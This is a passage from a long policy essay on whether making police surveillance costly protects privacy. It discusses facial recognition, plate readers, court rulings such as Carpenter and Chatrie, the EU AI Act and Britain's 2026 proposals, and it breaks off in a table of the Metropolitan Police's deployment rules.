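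Lehman also cites studies of ordinary surveillance cameras abroad, where crime fell by 19 percent in Medellín, 25 percent in Stockholm's underground stations and 20 percent in parts of Montevideo. In a Chinese study he cites, nearly tripling the number of cameras per person reduced crime by about 10 percent. Techdirt's scathing reply, *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* (2026), objects that the Chinese government controls the country's crime statistics. The Reason Foundation's objection applies to all four studies, because they show that a visible camera can deter people nearby, which a city can achieve without a searchable record of where everybody drives.

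The gain in certainty also looks small. Donovan (2026), in *A cop's case for Flock*, cites an estimate that police forces with the cameras catch 15.9 percent more car thieves. That would raise the national arrest rate for vehicle theft from 8.2 to 9.5 percent, or from about one theft in twelve to one in ten or eleven. It seems unlikely that legislators would cut sentences because of this change, or that many thieves would notice it.

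### Starting from the crime

Bambauer's other argument would hold even if facial recognition deterred nobody. In what she calls a suspect-driven investigation, officers have a hunch about somebody and look for evidence against that person. In a crime-driven one, they start with a photograph from the scene and use it to identify the person in it, which gives them less control over whose name comes up. If the name belongs to somebody rich or well connected, officers will find it harder to drop the lead quietly than if an informant had given them the name privately.

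Police also learn less about people from a face search than from tailing them, because the search reveals little beyond a name. Bambauer adds that a suspect is less likely to run, and officers are less likely to use force to stop him, if both know the police can easily find him again.

Bambauer's argument best fits retrospective facial recognition, because the police begin with an unsolved crime. A live deployment begins with a list of names. If the list is of people with outstanding warrants, Bambauer still approves, since a case already exists against each of them. But British police also look for people whom they do not suspect of a new offence. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching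 their conditions. Those checks started from a person rather than an unsolved crime, and Bambauer says in a note that suspect-driven programmes lack the benefits she describes.

Facial recognition can also make someone a suspect merely because they look like the offender. Writing for the Cato Institute, Fox describes Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Bambauer replies that witnesses choosing from a line-up also make mistakes, at least a fifth of the time by the estimate she uses, and that software does better. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats manual identification as reliable, but a witness looks at only a handful of people, while a search of millions of photographs is likely to find someone who closely resembles the offender, wherever that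 person lives. In both cases, the safeguard is for an officer to look for other evidence.

### Saving officers' time

The British case is more about saving officers' time than about sentences. The government paid £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, which promotes artificial intelligence in policing, said such tools let officers find wanted people faster and "focus more time on protecting victims and communities".

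If automated scanning shortens the search for wanted people, officers have more time to help victims. Scanning has little effect on most passers-by, because the software deletes their biometric templates immediately. Officers will probably also stop fewer innocent people for each wanted person they find than they would if they worked from descriptions, because they approach people only after an alert.

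Donovan spent five years as a police officer in London and now serves in the southeastern United States. He writes that before plate readers, he would pull over a car because it was the same colour as the suspect's and check the driver's licence. In his account, manual policing intruded on innocent drivers and usually let the thief get away.

Automated alerts also lead to bad stops. The Reason Foundation reports that the Institute for Justice, a law firm that brings civil liberties cases, has found at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of plate-reader errors, some of them at gunpoint. The cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases. In most of the others, somebody typed in the wrong information or misunderstood the result. Thirty-one is small compared with the number of stops Donovan describes, although nobody has counted either kind properly.

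A correct reading can also make an officer too sure. In 2025 a camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, recorded a truck matching Chrisanna Elser's at about the time somebody stole a parcel. An officer issued her a summons on that basis alone and declined to look at the video she offered. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the police dropped the case. An officer with only a vague description would have had to ask more questions.

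Mahmood and Murray gave no figures for how long officers take to find a wanted person with and without the cameras. The Met reported that crime in Croydon, in south London, fell by 10.5 percent during a six-month pilot of fixed cameras, but this compares Croydon with itself a year earlier, not with similar places without cameras.

Deleting face templates is the police's strongest answer to the fear that the state will keep a record of everyone's movements. A permanent record of every face that passed would help police find witnesses and suspects when somebody reported a robbery the next day, so by deleting the templates they choose to make that work slower. Defenders of deletion may not notice that the government therefore already accepts some inefficiency for the sake of privacy. Its disagreement with people such as Hartzog is about how much inefficiency to accept.

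### Privacy as one cost among others

Simmons, who compared criminal justice to an industry, offers a way to decide how much. He treats surveillance as a process with two inputs, the money police spend and the privacy people lose:

(administrative cost + privacy cost) × productivity = expected benefit

The benefit of surveillance is the chance that it will help convict the right person, multiplied by the seriousness of the crime, plus a similar term for crimes it prevents. Productivity is the benefit to society per unit of cost, counting both money and lost privacy. Tapping a phone for a month is cheap but very intrusive, while watching a house from the street for a month is expensive but intrudes little.

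In this scheme, a cheaper method is better if nothing else changes. Simmons says that Alito and other judges who treat low cost as a reason for suspicion "have the analysis backward", because they count a saving as part of the harm. Bankston and Soltani estimate that using a GPS tracker for 28 days instead of following a driver with five cars saves $184,560. If both methods yield the same evidence, Simmons should prefer the tracker unless the extra privacy the driver loses is worth more than that.

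He writes that the argument that high costs lead police to focus on suspects they already have evidence against has "intuitive appeal". But he considers cost too crude a guide, because police will not necessarily use a cheaper method more widely. He thinks courts should look at how much intrusion actually occurs.

But his equation rates only one search at a time. A force that switches from cars to trackers can follow about 800 times as many people on the same budget, and the total loss of privacy grows with the number followed. The benefit grows more slowly, because the police start with their strongest suspects and each further search is less likely to catch anyone. Simmons sees this problem with cameras. He says one camera in a park intrudes no more than an officer strolling through it, but he finds the comparison harder to accept once cameras cover every street.

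Simmons's own reasoning also gives a reason to raise the price of surveillance. Police do not bear the loss of privacy themselves, so he expects them to overuse cheap, intrusive methods. Economists usually address this kind of problem by charging whoever causes the harm. Charging police for each person scanned, and spending the money on some other public service, would discourage casual use without wasting anyone's time, unlike paying an officer to sit idle beside each tracker. Simmons prefers a legal remedy, in which police need stronger evidence before they may use less productive methods.

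Simmons has become more firmly in favour of cheap methods over time. *Implementing the Change*, the conclusion to his book *Smart Surveillance* (2019), makes encouraging lower-cost surveillance one of four principles for courts and policymakers. His approach can also count against the police. According to a review of the book in the online law journal Jotwell, he suggests that many cities could not justify their stop-and-frisk practices on the available data.

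Another of Simmons's principles is to encourage what he calls binary searches, which reveal only whether something illegal is present. The usual example is a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs. When Simmons weighs the loss of privacy from a sniff, he also counts the physical search that follows an alert, even a mistaken one. By some estimates, only 26 to 44 percent of dogs' alerts are correct. Live facial recognition is similar, since police learn nothing about a passer-by who sets off no alert. It is not quite binary, because a match means only that somebody is on a list, and as the Carnival stops show, people can be on the list without having done anything new.

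### Scanning everyone instead of singling people out

Hadjimatheou (2014), in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, disputes the common criticism that mass scanning treats everybody as a suspect. In her account, to stigmatise people is to mark them out as having some undesirable characteristic, and police cannot do that by treating everyone the same. An airport that screens every passenger accuses no one, but a guard who pulls one traveller from the queue humiliates that person in front of the others. If guards keep choosing travellers who look alike, they also strengthen a prejudice against the whole group.

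Hadjimatheou thinks discrimination is least likely when officers either check everybody or need solid evidence against a particular person. The risk is highest in between, when they act on profiles or hunches.

She also thinks critics are wrong to judge such checks by how few offenders they catch. Airport metal detectors are there to deter people from carrying weapons, so a detector that finds nothing may be working perfectly.

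This is a strong argument for airports, but Hadjimatheou does not extend it to policing in general. She thinks untargeted surveillance is easiest to justify when it enforces the rules of an activity on the people taking part, as speed cameras do with drivers. Crimes can happen anywhere, and a system that tried to deter them all would have to be as pervasive as the one in Orwell's *1984*. It would also intrude on many more innocent people, and officials might later find other uses for the data. She mentions British concern about police using number-plate records to identify people near protests.

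Two of her examples count against scanning a high street. In one, a tax authority watches the drivers of a certain kind of car because they are more likely to evade tax. This singles them out, since the tax rule has nothing to do with driving. In the other, a school with a bad reputation puts metal detectors at its gates. Every pupil walks through them, but the authorities have singled out the school. Live facial recognition at a crime hotspot has something in common with both, because the warrants have nothing to do with what shoppers are there to do, and the police picked the street because of its crime.

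The equal treatment ends when the system issues an alert. Police then single out one person on a busy pavement as someone who may be wanted for a crime. Hadjimatheou herself accepts that this is stigmatising, and that the stigma grows with the seriousness of the suspicion and the number of people watching. Her argument therefore supports the scan much more strongly than the stop. The deterrent is also weaker than at an airport, because a wanted person who sees the van can usually take another street.

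### Who pays when the police are slow

The moral objection to deliberate inefficiency is that it harms victims of crime. *Stop Freaking Out About Flock* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of Lehman's own institute, says "Everyday citizens will pay the price". Police have always failed some victims for lack of staff, but nobody chose which ones. Suppose officers have a clear photograph of a rapist and could identify him in a minute. If a rule forbids the search to keep policing laborious, somebody has decided that this victim should bear the burden of protecting everyone else.

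Deliberately inefficient surveillance would do more harm to victims in poor places. Donovan notes that nearly half of American police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers and that a typical department spends about $1 million a year. A Flock camera costs $3,000 a year, 0.3 percent of that budget. Such a department could never afford to have five cars follow one man, as a large city force sometimes can.

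The other part of the objection is that inefficient policing leaves too much to luck. If finding a wanted man depends on whether an officer remembers his face from the morning briefing, he can be caught while someone who did the same thing goes free. Bambauer calls the people police do catch an "unlucky minority", and they serve long sentences partly because so many others escape.

Defenders of inefficiency can answer that victims already bear the burden of other protections. Courts acquit some guilty people because they insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Fox argues that a free society deliberately accepts some risk of crime. But unlike the standard of proof, which helps people against whom the evidence is weak, a high price for surveillance helps anyone the police cannot afford to look for, however strong the evidence. That effect is difficult to defend in the example of the photograph.

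A better answer is that cheap surveillance also harms people. The Reason Foundation mentions a police chief in Kansas who used Flock's cameras to stalk his former girlfriend. Lehman would address such cases with a 30-day limit on stored data, restricted access, approval by supervisors, a log of every search and penalties for misuse. Fox criticizes rules like these, arguing that audit logs record abuse without preventing it.

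Lehman could fairly respond that his argument about deterrence applies to officers too. If thieves behave better when they expect the police to catch them, so should officers, and a log makes officers easy to catch. But a log deters them only if somebody reads it and wants to act on it. Donovan must enter a case number and a reason for each search, and administrators in his department check these every month. An officer can still invent a reason, and a check by the department's own staff is not much use against its chief. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026) reports a warning from the National Policing Institute, a research body, that departments are adopting such tools far faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place.

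Scanning does not get rid of luck either. A wanted man who shops in a street with a scanning van may be arrested that afternoon, while another who shops a mile away is not caught. Bambauer believes that this problem would be solved once scanning costs almost nothing, because police would have no excuse for scanning only some neighbourhoods. The fairness she wants therefore depends on scanning nearly everywhere, yet she says that her defence does not cover mass surveillance.

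She could reconcile the two if police scanned everywhere and stored nothing, and she expected American courts to stop them from keeping records of everybody's movements. The courts were slow to act on number plates. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment. By then Flock had about 120,000 cameras recording some 20 billion plates a month.

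## The case for legal limits in place of practical ones

People who favour legal limits accept that police will have cheap cameras, and want legislators or judges to write rules that restore the protection expense used to provide. They prefer rules because a rule can depend on the reason for a search. Laborious identification makes it as hard for police to trace a rapist from a clear photograph as to trace an officer's former girlfriend, whereas a rule can permit the first search and forbid the second. It is hard to write rules that do everything the expense did, because it limited the police in several ways at once without anyone having designed it to.

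### Equilibrium adjustment

In the United States, judges have written most of these rules by deciding what counts as a search. The law professor Orin Kerr explained how in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), on which Bankston and Soltani based their tenfold rule. Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any special tools, and the law gives police a certain amount of power to find evidence. When a new invention makes evidence much easier for police to get, judges tend to tighten the rules, and when one makes it much harder to get, they tend to loosen them. In both cases they are trying to return police power to roughly its earlier level.

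Cars, for example, helped criminals. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, because the driver could be gone before they found a judge. Beepers helped the police. The Court let officers track a beeper without a warrant on a public road, where they learned little that they could not have seen by following the car. It required a warrant when the beeper was inside a house, because officers then learned something they could not otherwise have known without going in.

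Kerr also advises judges to wait until a technology has stabilized before ruling on it, because an early ruling may rest on a wrong guess about how people will use it.

Kerr's theory describes these cases well, but judges have no unit for measuring police power, which is why Bankston and Soltani proposed using money. Judges also have to count the gains to both police and offenders. Someone who thinks police catch too few offenders could accept Kerr's theory and still ask for looser rules.

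### Carpenter and Chatrie

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court considered how far the old protection extends to phone records. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained records of Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The records located the phone about 101 times a day, to within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Five justices held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search, for which police generally need a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts repeated Justice Alito's point from *Jones* that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He called the decision narrow, left open whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant, and said he was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

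The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with the shorter periods. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone, but police did not know who he was. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were inside a mapped boundary at a given time. For users who had switched on its Location History feature, Google was then recording their location about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

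Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the boundary. Officers then picked three, and Google gave their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, held that it made no difference that the police had looked at only two hours of data or had got it from a company. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result on a different ground, that the data was Chatrie's property.

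Kagan repeated that officers once found long pursuit difficult and costly, and wrote that phone records let them reconstruct anyone's past movements "easily and cheaply" and without choosing in advance whom to follow. But she did not make cost a legal test. The justices did not compare prices, and Kagan refused to exempt surveillance below some number of hours, partly because nobody could say where the cutoff should be.

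On Bankston and Soltani's figures, five agents in five cars could have followed Chatrie for two hours for $550, so the price of following him would not explain the result. Gorsuch asked why digital tracking should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. Kagan answered that the police could choose their two hours from a record of all his movements. To get the same record by hand, they would have had to start following him before the robbery, along with everyone else who might go near the credit union, which no police force could have paid for.

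The justices left open whether the search was lawful and sent the case back to the Court of Appeals to consider whether the warrant was good enough at each step. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, and left them to choose whose movements and names to ask for. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the later steps were unlawful. She pointed out that officers had first asked for full data on all 19 devices and cut the request only because Google insisted. Chatrie may still gain nothing, because the lower court can allow the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

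Alito dissented, although the majority quoted his *Jones* opinion on cost. He had accepted short-term monitoring in *Jones*, and here he argued that two hours was too short to reveal much, that a credit union is a public place, and that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location. He said the majority's rule came down to whether police could easily get location data with a technology that did not exist in "an earlier age", and predicted that the rule would extend beyond location. That criticism is a bit unfair, since Kagan also relied on how revealing the data was and on people carrying their phones into homes. But it is a reasonable warning about Kerr's approach, because almost every digital record is easier to get than what came before it. Justice Barrett, who accepted *Carpenter*, also dissented.

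By the time of the ruling, geofence warrants had mostly stopped working. Google, the only company known to respond to them, began storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer them. This change in effect created a new practical limit, and it probably protected more people than the ruling did.

The growth in geofence warrants is also awkward for supporters of legal limits. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The number grew more than elevenfold in two years even though officers were already going to a judge, as these supporters usually recommend.

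### What the rulings mean for cameras in public

American courts would probably still not treat an ordinary deployment of live facial recognition as a search. In *Chatrie*, Kagan distinguished phones from the beeper in *Knotts* partly because the driver there was in plain view on public roads. A camera above a shopping street records only what passers-by could see, and if police follow the Met's practice, the software does not keep templates of people who trigger no alert.

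A network of cameras that stored every face with a time and place would be much closer to Google's database. Police could wait for a crime and then look up where anyone had been. The network would cover only public places, but so did the GPS tracker in *Jones*, and five justices thought four weeks of that was too much. If judges decided that looking someone up in such a network was a Fourth Amendment search, police could not defend it by saying they had looked at only one afternoon. The Oklahoma ruling on number plates suggests that some judges are ready to rule this way.

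If American judges continue like this, they will restrict stored records but not live facial matching. A city could then scan 30,000 shoppers on a Saturday without justifying it under the Fourth Amendment, and any limit would have to come from a legislature. British courts already require police to justify such scans.

### Matching the reason to the intrusion

Kagan and Alito were arguing over an all-or-nothing choice. Police usually need a warrant based on probable cause if their conduct counts as a search, but otherwise the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it. The American law professor Christopher Slobogin has long argued for a sliding scale instead. In *Privacy at Risk* (2007), he proposes that the justification police need should be roughly proportionate to how intrusive their method is.

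A model statute he published in 2012 illustrates how this would work when police track one person in public. For up to 20 minutes, officers need only a legitimate policing purpose. Between 20 minutes and 48 hours they need reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. Beyond 48 hours they need probable cause. The two hours in *Chatrie* would fall in the middle category, which seems more natural than either position the justices took.

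In a study published in 1993, Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked people to rate the intrusiveness of 50 police methods. Asking people is better than leaving judges to guess what the public expects, but people may get used to a method and stop minding it, a problem Alito raised in *Jones*.

Live facial recognition does not fit the scale easily. The intrusion on each passer-by is small, so a small reason would justify it, but for nearly all of them the police have no reason at all. For searches of whole groups, Slobogin instead wants a legislature to authorise them and police to apply them evenly or by some neutral criterion, so that the people who bear the burden can vote against it. This works when a search falls on everybody, but less well if the cameras go up in a few neighbourhoods and most voters live elsewhere.

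Slobogin's principle also helps to separate useful friction from waste, because useful friction is lighter for police who have a better reason to act. An officer with a fingerprint can persuade a judge in an afternoon that a suspect is probably a burglar, while an officer with only a hunch may never manage it. An agent who sits idle beside a GPS tracker costs $50 an hour whether the driver is a kidnapper or the sheriff's political opponent. That expense can still make police rank their targets, but they will rank them by their own priorities, so a dishonest sheriff could still spend the money on tracking an opponent.

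Useful friction, however, does much less to limit how many people police can follow. Suppose a warrant for a GPS tracker takes three hours of an agent's time, or $150. Tracking someone for 28 days then costs $390 instead of $240, and a budget of $1 million covers 2,564 people instead of 4,166. Five-car teams could have followed only five people on the same budget. The warrant filters out people whom police have no good reason to follow, and perhaps a legal limit should do no more than that. But it will not satisfy people who think the danger lies in the number of people under surveillance.

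### The tyrant test

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, also an American law professor, considers trusting the police, regulating the details and banning the technology, and finds all three inadequate. He proposes instead to assume that whoever holds the power will abuse it, and to work out which checks would stop them. His model is the Fourth Amendment, whose drafters feared a tyrannical central government. He wants several institutions, including local communities and courts, to hold real authority over the technology, and individuals to have enforceable rights.

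This is close to what happened by accident when following a man took 17 agents, any of whom could object. It is also a demanding test. A police force's own policy fails it because the chief can rewrite the policy. A duty to delete templates does better, because a tyrant cannot search data that no longer exists, but he could immediately end deletion and use the cameras already on the lamp posts. Applied strictly, the test supports having fewer cameras, which makes it awkward for people who want to accept the technology and regulate it. It is probably most useful for finding the weak points in a set of rules.

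### Which rule replaces which effect of cost

Because following people was expensive, police had to rank their targets and depend on the consent of many colleagues, and large operations were easier to notice. The table compares how far six common rules restore each effect.

| Rule | Ranking of targets | Consent of many people | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial authorisation | Hardly: a judge sees one request at a time | Partly: one outsider must agree | No |
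| List of serious offences | Roughly: police must leave out minor cases | No | No |
| Cap on watchlist size | Yes: to add a face, police must drop another | No | No |
| Limits of time and place | Yes, but of streets, not people | No | No |
| Published notice | No | Indirectly: residents can object beforehand | Yes |
| Deletion | Partly: police must choose people beforehand | No | No |

A cap on the watchlist is the closest substitute for having only five places. Once a list capped at 500 faces is full, an officer who wants to add someone has to argue that this person matters more than somebody already on it. But the cap is imprecise, since whoever sets it cannot know how many dangerous people are at large. It also does nothing for passers-by, whom the cameras scan however long the list is. To reduce the number of scans, a legislature has to limit when and where the cameras run.

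Requiring police to give public notice restricts them more than cost did, because the teams who followed people covertly tried to stay hidden. The human rights group Liberty wants British police to announce live facial recognition deployments at least 14 days ahead unless there is an urgent need. Residents could then object or take another route. People on the watchlist could also avoid the cameras, which is a serious drawback if police want to arrest them and a smaller one if police want to keep them away from a particular event.

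No single rule in the table reproduces all the effects of needing 17 agents. A judge is more independent than a colleague, but hears only what the police put in the application and cannot see what happens on the street afterwards. A legislature that wanted all those effects would have to combine several rules, at least one of which would have to limit the amount of surveillance directly.

### The European Union's rules

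The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) combines several of them. Since February 2025, police in the EU may not use real-time remote biometric identification, the Act's term for live facial recognition and similar systems, in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to find particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
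- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

Even then, police may use the exceptions only if their own country has passed a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the Act. Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete everything they obtained.

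The list of crimes restricts police more than the four-year threshold does. The maximum sentence for theft in England is seven years, so a threshold alone would let police search for many shoplifters, but ordinary theft is not on the EU's list. Police in the EU probably could not have checked for registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival, because most of those people were not suspects in any new crime. The Act also lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals. It sets no numerical cap, but a standing list of 10,000 faces is hard to reconcile with that rule.

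Police face lighter rules when they search recorded footage than when they scan faces live. They can get approval up to 48 hours afterwards, and need none when they first try to identify a suspect from evidence directly linked to a crime. The difference makes sense if scanning a crowd is the main harm, but a force could record the crowd and search the footage the next day, which would intrude on the same people. The drafters saw part of this problem and counted searches after a short delay as real time, but they didn't say how short the delay must be.

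### Britain's proposals of November 2026

Britain is outside the EU, and its police already use live facial recognition routinely, so ministers have had to add limits to an existing practice. They consulted from December 2025 to February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails. On 4 November 2026 ministers announced a framework that will go into a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales.

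The Home Office plans a new independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using facial recognition if the force breaks the rules. A statutory code of practice will set standards for all forces, and a separate code will cover businesses such as shops. Police will have to use independently tested software. The framework will also cover other public bodies and similar technologies (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026).

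The closest thing to a limit on targets is a planned law requiring police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. Officers could meet this condition in almost any busy place. Suppose a watchlist holds 10,000 people who all live in London, a city of about 9 million, and move around like everyone else. Among 30,000 passers-by on a street, police should expect about 33 of them. Even if wanted people were ten times less likely than others to visit that street, police should expect about three. A longer watchlist would make the condition easier to meet, and a cap on its length would make it harder.

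Ministers seem to want a minimum level of seriousness before police use the cameras. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use them to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. Nobody was proposing that use, so her example does little to settle whether police should use the cameras to find shoplifters or people who have missed a court date.

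William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, welcomed the plans on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he also asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a given use works and is acceptable, and what would go into the Act and what into the code. The last question matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act, so an abusive government could more easily weaken limits set only in the code.

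Campaign groups had mostly set out their positions before the announcement. Liberty (2026) welcomed the government's commitment to legislation in May. It wants something like the EU's model, and its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) calls for a limited list of purposes and independent authorisation. Privacy International would prohibit live and operator-initiated facial recognition altogether, along with any use at protests. After the announcement, TechRadar reported that privacy groups were still calling the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". The groups disagree about whether any rule can make scanning a crowd acceptable. The government's plans could satisfy Liberty, depending on the details, but not Privacy International.

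*Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) takes a middle position on who should give permission. It recommends graduated authorisation, with independent approval for specified kinds of deployment. This roughly applies Slobogin's scale to permission, and judges would not have to approve every search.

Someone has to approve and check the searches, and Webster also asked whether the new watchdog would have enough resources. British forces run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database. If an inspector spent 15 minutes on each, checking them all would take 6,250 hours a month, or about 40 full-time inspectors. Software has made searches cheap but hasn't reduced the cost of inspectors, so the watchdog's budget will largely determine how many searches anyone outside the police reviews.

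## Who chooses the targets: officers on the street, or watchlists and deployment plans

Defenders of inefficient surveillance argue that a force able to watch only a few people has to choose them carefully. This is plausible for following someone around the clock, which takes about 17 agents, but much less so for stopping a stranger in the street, which takes an officer a few minutes. Live facial recognition is mostly an alternative to street stops, because the cameras look for wanted people in a crowd and do not follow anybody.

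### Stopping people on a hunch

In September 2003 police in London's Docklands searched Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest at an arms fair. They used section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which let a senior officer authorise searches across an area for up to 28 days if this seemed "expedient" for preventing terrorism. The police had renewed the authorisation for all of London without a break since early 2001. Under it, any officer in uniform could search anybody for things a terrorist might use, without suspecting them of anything.

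The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this power in 2010. Holgate and Farbey explain that the guidance covered how officers should carry out a search but did not limit their decision to make one.

Police carried out all of these searches by hand, yet the annual number more than tripled without any new technology, from 33,177 in 2004–05 to 117,278 in 2007–08. The European judges noted that none had uncovered a terrorism offence. They also mentioned a finding by the government's reviewer of terrorism law that officers had searched some white people only to make the ethnic statistics look more balanced. This was clearly arbitrary targeting, and the labour involved did not prevent it.

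A change in the law did much more. In 2011 ministers replaced section 44 with a narrower power that a senior officer could authorise only if they reasonably suspected that an act of terrorism would take place. Police in Great Britain did not use it until 2017. Some of the old searches presumably continued under other powers, but the drop was still very large.

In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power, which lets officers search people for knives and other weapons, again without having to suspect them. Before any officer went out, someone had to authorise the searches, and that person needed a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, that the power was necessary and proportionate to the danger. The authorisation had to cover a defined area for a limited time, and the police had to record their grounds in writing. The officer then had to tell the person being searched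 what the power was and why the search was happening. Judges will therefore accept a good deal of discretion on the street if somebody has already limited it in a way that a court can check. The Met's rules for facial recognition follow the same pattern.

Most searches in England and Wales require reasonable suspicion of the individual, but that has not made them even-handed. In the year to March 2023, police carried out 24.5 searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people, according to Home Office figures. About seven in ten searches led to no further action. The search rates are based on the resident population, not the people on the street, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from prejudice. But two years earlier, during the pandemic, the ratio was seven to one. Patterns of offending probably don't change that fast, so a good part of the gap must depend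 on how police decide to use the power.

Police in England and Wales make more than half a million searches a year. If each takes two officers 15 minutes, that comes to about 250,000 hours, or less than two hours a year per officer. Searches take up so little of officers' time that they have hardly any reason to be selective.

### Recognising a stranger's face

Manual identification also depends on officers recognising people they have never met, and people are bad at this. In experiments that the psychologist Vicki Bruce and colleagues published in 1999, volunteers tried to find a man shown in a clear video image among ten photographs taken on the same day. They failed about 30 percent of the time when he was there, and about 30 percent of them picked somebody when he was not.

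Practice does not seem to help much. David White and colleagues reported in 2014 that Australian passport officers, who compare faces for a living, accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Officers with long service did no better than new ones. In a 2001 review of many experiments, Christian Meissner and John Brigham also found that people were about one and a half times as likely to wrongly "recognise" a face of another race as one of their own.

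A force that spends more on manual identification has more officers looking for people, but each officer still makes these mistakes. The cost of manual identification therefore limited how many people officers could look for, but did not make them more likely to stop the right one.

The same weakness affects officers who check an alert. The software flags people because they resemble someone who is wanted, so when an alert is false, the officer has to tell apart two unusually similar faces. That is harder than the passport officers' task, at least when the impostors they saw were less closely matched.

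### A state that paid for surveillance by hand

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual example of mass surveillance without computers. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 of the country's some 16.4 million people, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers. At the same ratio, England and Wales would need about 340,000 full-time staff, more than twice their number of police officers.

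Labour limited what the Stasi could do. If following one person around the clock took 17 agents, all 91,000 staff, doing nothing else, could have followed about 5,400 people, or one East German in 3,000. The Stasi got round this by using methods that needed fewer staff. It opened letters, tapped telephones and relied on informers, who reported on colleagues and neighbours in the course of ordinary life and needed only an occasional meeting with an officer. It kept files on millions of people.

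High costs therefore do not stop a government that is willing to pay them and cannot be voted out. They probably matter more in a democracy, because a parliament would notice a request for 340,000 secret policemen and most likely refuse it. This seems to me the best historical argument for costly surveillance, and it does not depend on how carefully individual officers choose whom to stop.

 The Met's cameras need so few staff that no comparable request would ever reach Parliament.

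### The "who" and "where" questions

When a camera scans everyone who walks past, no officer has to decide which passers-by look suspicious. Instead, somebody decides beforehand whose faces go on the watchlist and where the van will park. In *Bridges*, the challenge to South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal called these the "who question" and the "where question", and in 2020 it found that the force had no adequate answer to either.

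Some of the South Wales watchlist categories were objective, such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant. But officers could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean anybody. The force's documents gave no criteria for choosing a location. Data protection law required only that a deployment be necessary for a proper law enforcement purpose, so individual officers were more or less free to choose both whom to look for and where. The judges did approve of the immediate deletion of unmatched faces, which they called crucial.

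Lawyers for the claimant, Ed Bridges, argued that police should scan only where they had reason to think wanted people might be present, only at places such as airports and big public gatherings, and only for serious criminals. Neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal thought the legality test required any of these limits. The test requires a force to say in advance whom it will look for and where, but the force can define both broadly.

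### The Metropolitan Police's rules

The Met's current policy on who chooses the targets dates from 11 September 2024. Big Brother Watch says its legal challenge led to the policy, although the Met had decided to review the old one in March 2024, two months before the claim. During the case, the Met accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could look more permissive than it intended.

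Under the new policy, police may deploy live facial recognition only in three "use cases". The last column of the table comes from the Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), and covers January to early September.

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Whom police may look for | Deployments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | A crime hotspot or missing-person hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | Five categories of people at crime hotspots; all missing people the Met is seeking at missing-person hotspots | More than 200, all at crime hotspots |
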